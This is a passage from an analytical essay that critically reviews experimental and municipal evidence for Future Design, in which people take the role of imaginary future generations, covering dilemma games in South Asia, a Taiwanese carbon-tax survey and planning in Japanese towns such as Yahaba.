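In rural Bogra, far more groups held back. Saijo reports 74% without an imaginary future person and 86% with one. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, call the rural effect significant, but Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, say that the role did not work with the Bangladeshi public in general. The second description is better, because the gap in Bogra is not statistically significant. If there were 42 groups in each condition, as in Dhaka, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

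The researchers attribute the failure in Dhaka to its competitive way of life and its shortage of prosocial people, who made up about 20% of participants there, compared with 45% in Bogra. This seems to conflict with the result in Kochi, where the negotiator helped most in the less prosocial groups. One possible explanation is that a negotiator needs at least one sympathetic partner. Most groups in Dhaka had no prosocial members. Among these, 3 of 26 groups without a minister chose the sustainable option, as did 1 of 27 with one. Among groups with exactly one prosocial member, 1 of 7 chose it without a minister and 4 of 8 with one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the minister may have had some effect in groups where one member was prosocial.

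### Future ahead and back

Shahrier and his colleagues then tried giving the role to all three members instead of one. In the procedure they call "future ahead and back", the members first imagine that they are the next group and spend up to five minutes deciding what they would ask the current group to do. Then they return to their real position and discuss the choice again. If their choice matches the request, it stands; otherwise, they decide by an anonymous majority vote.

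With this procedure, 39 of 48 groups in Dhaka (81%) chose the sustainable option. The difference from the basic game was still very unlikely to be due to chance when the researchers compared whole chains, which avoids the statistical problem at Kochi. But the new groups played between June and September 2016, and the comparison groups in early 2015. The new groups were also more prosocial. Only 15 of the 48 had no prosocial members, compared with 26 of the 42 in the basic game. This can't explain the result, because even among groups with no prosocial members, 12 of 15 chose the sustainable option with the new procedure, compared with 3 of 26 in the basic game.

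It is less clear which part of the procedure works. Unlike the other groups, the new groups discussed the choice twice, and some of them voted in secret. Shahrier and colleagues suggest that playing the next group might create sympathy for it, or a wish to return a favour to one's imagined future self. They also suggest cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting positions. Anyone who has just asked the current group to hold back will find it embarrassing to take the money soon afterwards. If embarrassment is the main reason the procedure works, it could still be very useful, but the results would not show that people enjoy putting later generations first.

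Shahen and colleagues tested the same idea on people deciding alone, which removes group pressure. Fifty-five people played the basic game and 42 used future ahead and back. Each person made choices in 36 situations without knowing which one was real. The share of sustainable choices was 33.7% in the basic game and 44.5% with future ahead and back. A person-by-person comparison gives p = 0.072, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The difference is very convincing if all 3,492 choices are counted separately, but they came from only 97 people.

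That comparison may understate the procedure's effect, because only a third of the people who used it were prosocial, compared with 55% in the basic game. In a statistical model that adjusts for this difference and for the repeated choices, the effect is about 16 percentage points and clearly significant. Future ahead and back therefore probably works on individuals, but much less strongly than it did on the groups in Dhaka.

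### Accountability and the veil of ignorance

Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues (2019) tested the accountability mechanism on residents of Kathmandu and three other Nepali cities in *Accountability as a resolution for intergenerational sustainability dilemma*. Each group wrote down the reasons for its choice and its advice to later groups, and the researchers passed these on. Nobody had to pretend to be someone else. Advisers in the dilemma game gain nothing if later groups do well, unlike those in earlier experiments, which had shown that advice can help players cooperate.

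Saijo reports that sustainable choices rose from 64% to 85%. Timilsina and colleagues also tried including an imaginary future person in each group, but these groups chose the sustainable option less often than groups that had to give reasons. The improvement could come from having to justify a decision to later groups or, for every group after the first, from reading what earlier groups wrote. Comparing only the first groups would help to separate the two effects, because they write reasons but have none to read.

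The Nepali results also make the explanation for Dhaka look too simple. Both studies recruited working people in large South Asian cities, yet groups in the basic game chose the smaller sum about twice as often in Nepal as in Dhaka. City life by itself evidently doesn't make people choose the larger sum. Because the baseline rates differ so much, comparing the effects of different procedures tested in different countries is also risky.

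Saijo lists the veil of ignorance among the mechanisms that failed in the laboratory, but the experiment he cites had mixed results. Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo (2021), in *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements*, used a game in which players decide one after another how much to leave for the next. Before learning their place in the order, the players agreed on a rule for everyone. The veil was "very powerful" at getting them to agree on a sustainable rule, but keeping the agreement was harder, because even a small incentive to break it could undo the whole arrangement. Kobayashi identified this weakness in theory, and it counts against relying on the veil alone.

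### A carbon tax and environmental donations

Saijo co-authored all the dilemma-game studies above, so tests by other teams are especially useful. Kuo and colleagues ran one in Taiwan, an online survey completed in December 2021 and published in April 2026. Of the 950 people who gave valid responses, 469 had been randomly assigned to imagine taking a time machine to Taiwan in 2050 and to write about the scenery, the air and people's lives there. After the imagined trip, the researchers told them that they now represented future generations. The other 481 went straight to the policy questions.

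Everyone then compared five policies in pairs. Four were carbon taxes that would cut emissions to half their 2005 level by 2050, and the fifth had no tax and would let emissions rise by 41%. Imagining the future raised the probability of choosing a tax over no tax by 11.0 to 12.6 percentage points, depending on the tax. Kuo and colleagues write that people became "11% more likely" to choose one, but their figures are percentage points.

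Three of the taxes involved little obvious sacrifice. The most popular would add NT$11,000 a year to each person's electricity bill, but everyone would also get a rebate of NT$80,000, sales tax would fall and the economy would be 4.6% larger. The fourth is a better test of whether people will give something up. It would raise bills by the same amount, but the government would keep the revenue and the economy would shrink by 1.9%. Most people who had not imagined the future preferred no tax to this one. Imagining the future raised support for it by 12.6 points, the largest effect of the four.

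Even so, nobody in the survey paid a tax, and everyone received the same NT$50 voucher whatever they chose. The people who imagined 2050 also spent time writing about the environment, while the others had no comparable task. A third group that wrote about 2050 without representing anybody would have shown whether the role itself mattered.

Shaw and colleagues found that imagining the future did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations, whether the organisation worked on a short-term problem such as air pollution or a long-term one such as climate change. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the exercise failed because it asked people to imagine future living conditions but never told them to represent the people living in them. This evidence is indirect, because the explanation came after the results and donating money is different from choosing a policy for everyone.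 If the explanation is right, though, imagination alone is not enough, and much of the effect of imaginary future generations comes from the instruction to take somebody's side. That would make the worry about obedience at Kochi more serious.

### Whose future?

In most of these games, participants knew only that other people would come after them. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, tested whether it matters who those people are. They used a version of the game for individuals and registered their predictions in advance. In the first study, they sorted 1,393 people into two groups by their choices between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. One participant in ten was paid according to their choice in the game, and real people later played as the next generation.

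Players were grouped only by which of two painters they preferred, but this grouping changed how they treated their successors. Of those who believed the next player would belong to their own group, 58% chose the sustainable option, compared with 49% when they knew nothing about the next player and 41% when that player belonged to the other group.

The second study used nationality instead, and the differences were larger. Among 1,781 Japanese participants making hypothetical choices, 54% held back for future Japanese players, 42% for players of unknown nationality and 27% for future Chinese players. In both studies, people felt more responsible for future members of their own group. This may explain part of the favouritism, although the researchers asked about responsibility only after participants had chosen.

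This is a difficulty for a programme that aims to extend parents' care for their children to people who are not their relatives. Someone may be willing to sacrifice for their own town's descendants but still willing to leave a burden to another country's. Imada and colleagues suggest presenting climate change as a local problem, since people do more for their own group, but much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to people in other countries. Neither study included an imaginary future person, so they don't show whether playing someone from another country's future would narrow the gap.

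## How towns and governments deliberate as imaginary future people

In the laboratory, an imaginary future person knew what later groups would want because the experimenters had set the payoffs. Participants in a real Future Design session can't know what a town's residents will want in 2060, so they have to invent the future society before they can speak for it. They imagine themselves in 2060 at their current age, so a woman of seventy is still seventy and has all her experience. They describe life there, write a "future history" of how that society came about, and advise the people of today.

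Participants also don't give up any money, and no one knows in advance which option is sustainable. Researchers can't count sustainable choices as they did in the dilemma game, so the evidence from towns consists mostly of proposals, questionnaires and interviews.

### The stages of a session

The most detailed instructions come from Nakagawa (2024), in *Praxis of Future Design*, a manual for people who want to run sessions themselves. One of his examples is a three-hour workshop in February 2024 for about 40 people connected with Mount Fuji, including hut owners, guides and local officials. A full session has three stages:

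| Stage | Standpoint | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Present design | Today, looking ahead | Plan in the ordinary way |
| Past design | Today, looking back | Judge earlier decisions and send a message to the people who made them |
| Future design | The future, looking back at today | Describe life there, advise the present and write the future history |

The Mount Fuji group skipped present design because nearly the same people had already held an ordinary planning workshop. For past design, they read two newspaper articles from 1964. The first reported the opening of a toll road partway up the mountain, and the second, from four months later, reported record numbers of climbers. The participants were worried about overcrowding in 2024, and they described their own time to the people of 1964 and sent them a message. This was practice for the next stage, since the participants really are a future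 generation to the people of 1964. Saijo also has people imagine what would have happened if the earlier generation had decided differently.

The participants then imagined themselves living in 2054. The organisers asked them what the situation around Mount Fuji was like and how they were living, "striving for happiness". They had to use the present tense for 2054 and the past tense for 2024, so they had to treat a new limit of 4,000 climbers a day as something the prefecture had done long ago. Nakagawa finds that beginners need about 20 minutes to settle into the role, so this discussion lasted an hour. Groups with more time finish by writing the future history, which begins when their message reaches the present and ends in the world they have described.

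Planners already use backcasting, in which they choose a desirable future and work backwards to today. Saijo argues that backcasting starts from a future people today can already picture, whereas advice from imagined residents of 2050 may lead to one nobody had thought of. This is plausible, but showing it would require a direct comparison of the two techniques.

Nakagawa puts present design first so that participants can see afterwards how far their views have moved. Past design comes immediately before future design as a warm-up. Saijo reports that when past design comes first, participants give the future more weight in their ordinary planning. This may produce better plans, but participants then have less of a shift in their views to notice.

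The usual order also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the role. By the time people reach the future stage, they have often discussed the subject already and know one another better. A fair test would include a group that discussed the subject just as many times from today's standpoint.

### Yahaba's two formats

Yahaba is a commuter town of about 27,000 people in Iwate, in north-eastern Japan. In 2015 the national Cabinet Office asked local governments for long-term visions for 2060, and Yahaba held six sessions over half a year. Half the participants planned as themselves, while the other half wore happi, short festival coats, and planned as people living in 2060. The two groups then negotiated. Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2017) describe this as the first attempt to have groups of residents negotiate on behalf of future generations.

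The present groups mostly carried today's concerns forward, such as having enough nursing homes and free medical care for children. The future groups proposed a new transport system and a nature park on Mount Nansho in honour of Kenji Miyazawa, the author of *Night on the Galactic Railroad*, who often climbed the mountain. Saijo considers these ideas more creative, and he is probably right. But a park isn't obviously more useful to an ageing town than a nursing home, and proposing a park doesn't show that people are willing to sacrifice anything for later generations.

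When separate groups negotiated, each side defended its own period, and discussions often reached deadlock. In 2017 Yahaba therefore tried having every participant take both roles and reconcile the two views. Masters and Ramakrishnan report in *The Promise of Future Design* that this format is now widely used. It resembles the future ahead and back procedure from Dhaka, except that people speak as themselves first.

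For the 2017 trial, the town and a team of researchers invited 1,000 residents picked at random from the register and took the first 26 who accepted a paid place. Two groups discussed public housing and two discussed public facilities. In January they planned for 2050 as themselves, and in February they put on the coats and planned as residents of 2050. In March they could choose either standpoint but had to give reasons for their proposals and advice to the next generation, as in the accountability mechanism.

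Some groups changed their plans more than others. One housing group first wanted to rebuild homes in order of need, switched to consolidating and renovating existing homes when it spoke as people living in 2050, and finally proposed housing with childcare where people of different ages would mix. One facilities group kept its original plan for multi-purpose buildings with shops and added cooperation with the medical university. Another group in effect advised the next generation that the town would be fine as before.

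Questionnaire ratings on a five-point scale changed modestly after the session set in 2050. The average rating of welfare as a serious problem fell from 4.62 to 4.39. Concern about the town's finances rose from 4.23 to 4.43, and concern about population rose from 4.00 to 4.48. The researchers suggest that a town passes its debts and population decline on to the next generation, while each generation can deal with its own welfare problems.

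This seems at odds with Saijo's report that playing future people made Yahaba residents more compassionate towards neighbours on low incomes. Both may be true, since one group ended up proposing homes for vulnerable people and older people living alone. But the ratings also suggest that the future role may draw attention away from people who need help now.

Agreement that today's people are responsible for the problems under discussion rose from 3.25 after the second session to 4.00 after the third. The third session was also the one in which participants had to give reasons, so the future role may not explain the whole increase. Six of the 26 participants did not answer the final questionnaire, and the trial had no comparison group.

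The researchers also found that people who said they had thought as present residents tended to say they had thought as future ones too (r = 0.52). They take this as a sign that the two standpoints can coexist in one person, which is the hope behind the new format. But with only 20 respondents, the correlation could come partly from people who tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire.

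*What Do People Say When They Become "Future People"?* (Hiromitsu, Kitakaji and colleagues, 2021) analysed what residents of a Japanese town said while playing the role of future people. The residents became more interested in basic needs that all generations share. Being able to see things from another person's viewpoint seemed to help them argue for future people, and the setting of the discussion strongly affected how well they took on the role. The effect of the setting is a reason for caution about Nakagawa's claim that a beginner with a basic manual can run a session fairly easily, since participants may not manage to follow the instructions that the beginner gives them.

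### Water rates and the town plan

Yahaba's best-known result is a 6% increase in water rates, which took effect in 2018 with almost no opposition. Saijo reports that the residents who had planned for 2060 later discussed the town's water supply, which was becoming hard to maintain, and proposed that the town charge more for it. This is stronger evidence than the park, because residents asked for something that would cost them money.

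How much of this was due to Future Design is unclear. Ritsuji Yoshioka, who organised workshops in Yahaba, recalls that residents at the first waterworks workshop wanted both lower rates and safe, good-tasting water. The waterworks workshops included tours of purification plants and tasting sessions. Someone who has seen ageing equipment may accept a higher bill without imagining life in 2060. Residents would also benefit from reliable water, so they had a reason to accept the rise besides concern for later generations.

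Mayor Shozo Takahashi declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" in 2018. The town opened a Future Strategy Office in April 2019, which later became a department, and used the method to prepare its comprehensive plan. Saijo reports that 83% of the proposals for the plan came from people in the future role. This figure would be more informative if he also gave the number of people in each role and how long they had. It also doesn't show that the proposals were better, or that the town carried them out.

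Yahaba ran the process itself for its 2019 plan, with a town official, Masaaki Takahashi, in charge. In 2017 an official in one town had complained to Saijo that researchers came only to collect data and write papers. Kyoto University of Advanced Science's *Future Design Research Center (FDRC)* explains that Saijo responded with six principles, under which citizens lead and researchers stay in the background.

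He later wrote about the experience with two of the method's developers. Saijo cites their article, Takahashi, Nakagawa and Saijo (2024), *Toward a responsible exit from the research field*, for the claim that both residents and staff changed their "way of life and thinking". Staff who had only added a little originality to their supervisors' orders came to see it as their job to be creative on behalf of present and future citizens. Takahashi, Nakagawa and Saijo know the case very well, but they were also judging their own work.

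### Beyond Yahaba

By January 2019, users of the method included Suita, Matsumoto, Uji, Kyoto Prefecture and two national ministries (Tokyo Foundation, 2019). Others have since applied it to vacant houses in Maibara, medical care around Hida-Takayama and Kyoto City's plans to cut carbon emissions by 2050.

The Matsumoto sessions were about rebuilding the city hall. In ordinary discussions, residents asked for more service counters, more parking and a floor with a good view of the castle. Saijo reports that participants in the future role asked for none of these. They expected a smaller population, self-driving cars and more use of AI, and proposed a compact building linked to services elsewhere. If they were wrong about the technology, later residents would have too small a city hall.

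Some places have kept using the method after the researchers left. Participants in Uji's 2018 workshops formed a citizens' group, which was still active in 2024. In Kijo, an employee who had encountered Future Design in staff training used it to rethink the town's newsletter and later its comprehensive plan. Nakagawa learned of this only afterwards.

In 2023, the Ministry of Finance set up a Future Design group that has run workshops for local governments, companies and schools. In an interview for the Research Institute for Humanity and Nature's *Research in Conversation* (2025), Nakagawa was excited by this but described the ministry's use of the method as "very minor" so far. After a small trial around 2023, Kyushu University planned to have 60 trained staff teach Future Design to all of its roughly 2,700 new students each year, starting in autumn 2025. In a November 2025 article, Saijo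 still describes this as a plan and gives no results.

Abroad, two Dutch practitioners had taken nearly 400 people through Future Design sessions by 2024. Saijo and his colleagues have proposed that G7 leaders spend part of their meetings as imaginary leaders of 2050. Think 7, a group that makes proposals to the G7, adopted the idea in 2022, but by November 2025 the leaders had not tried it.

In March 2025 Saijo suggested that the United Nations' planned Special Envoy on Future Generations use the method with people of all ages. He argued that older people often make the best imaginary future people, because they don't expect to be alive in 2050 and can set aside their own interests. He said this view came from "extensive research and practical experiments". His journal article that November is a better guide to how much is known. In it, he called his comparison of age groups a subjective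 evaluation, "not based on rigorous academic research".

### Who authorised them?

Ota asks whether any living person can properly speak for the unborn. The question matters more once a town uses the results in its planning, because nobody has authorised the participants to speak for future people. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together ordinary residents to study an issue and make recommendations, get part of their legitimacy from random selection. Saijo replies that Future Design can't insist on random selection because nobody can randomly sample people who don't exist.

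A town can draw a random sample of the living people who will play future residents. Yahaba came close in 2017, when it invited 1,000 residents at random, but the 26 who took part were the quickest to accept the paid invitation, and 18 of them were women. People who volunteer to spend several sessions thinking about 2050 may already care about it more than their neighbours do.

Saijo accepts that volunteers alone don't confer legitimacy. He says that in Yahaba people voted on specific measures that fitted the town's strategic goals, and the town did not adopt the future groups' visions unchanged. He doesn't make clear whether the voters were the participants or residents in general, and a vote among volunteers would add little legitimacy. He has also considered giving everyone in a municipality a turn in the future role. This would answer the complaint that a few residents speak for the rest,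 but people who haven't been born still couldn't give their permission under any procedure.

Future Design may not need that permission if its participants only give advice. A council can consider the case for higher water rates on its merits, whoever makes it. The objection is much more serious if officials treat the advice as what future generations want. A town could guard against this by asking several groups to imagine different futures, as Ota suggested, and publishing their disagreements.

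Organisers can also influence what participants imagine. Saijo acknowledges that facilitators sometimes steer discussions unintentionally, so some practitioners limit their involvement. Nakagawa explains that written instructions asking participants how they are "leading a happy life" in 2050 invite overly optimistic answers, while asking how they are "striving to find happiness" leaves room for hardship. For Kochi, he suggests telling participants that a huge earthquake struck in 2035. The Mount Fuji organisers added a list of keywords, including tourism and mountain worship, that reflected their own concerns.

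These are sensible ways to get a useful discussion, but they give whoever writes the instructions a lot of power. A finance ministry, for example, has its own reasons for wanting people to worry about public debt. If it asks them to imagine inheriting that debt, their support for spending cuts will be less informative than it looks. Publishing the instructions with the results would help outsiders judge how much the organisers had shaped the results.

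There is little evidence on how long a change of mind lasts. Interviews with Yahaba participants suggest that some kept both perspectives for a while, and the Uji group lasted at least six years. But people who join such a group are the most likely to have stayed interested. Saijo wrote in 2022 that people who have activated their futurability don't seem to return easily to their earlier state. By 2025 he was calling for long-term studies to find out.

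### Assemblies and commissioners

A randomly selected citizens' assembly represents living residents better than Future Design does, but nothing in its structure makes it consider people in 2060. Masters and Ramakrishnan suggest asking members of such assemblies to take the role of imaginary future residents. This seems better than choosing between the two approaches, since random selection and role play don't conflict.

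Wales took another approach with its Well-being of Future Generations Act, which created a Future Generations Commissioner to represent unborn citizens in policy decisions. Like participants in Future Design, the commissioner has to guess what those citizens would want, but has a public mandate from an elected legislature. The post also continues after a workshop ends, so the commissioner can check whether a council has followed the advice it received. However, the commissioner speaks to decision-makers from outside, while Future Design asks them to adopt a future perspective themselves. The commissioner's office held a Future Design workshop in Cardiff in late 2024, so the two approaches can work together.

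Nakagawa hopes that parliaments and local assemblies will eventually use the method. He would like parties to argue from the perspective of future generations, though he doesn't expect the method to end their disputes. Elected members would have the public mandate that volunteers lack, but they would still have to defend their decisions at the next election to voters who had not done the exercise.
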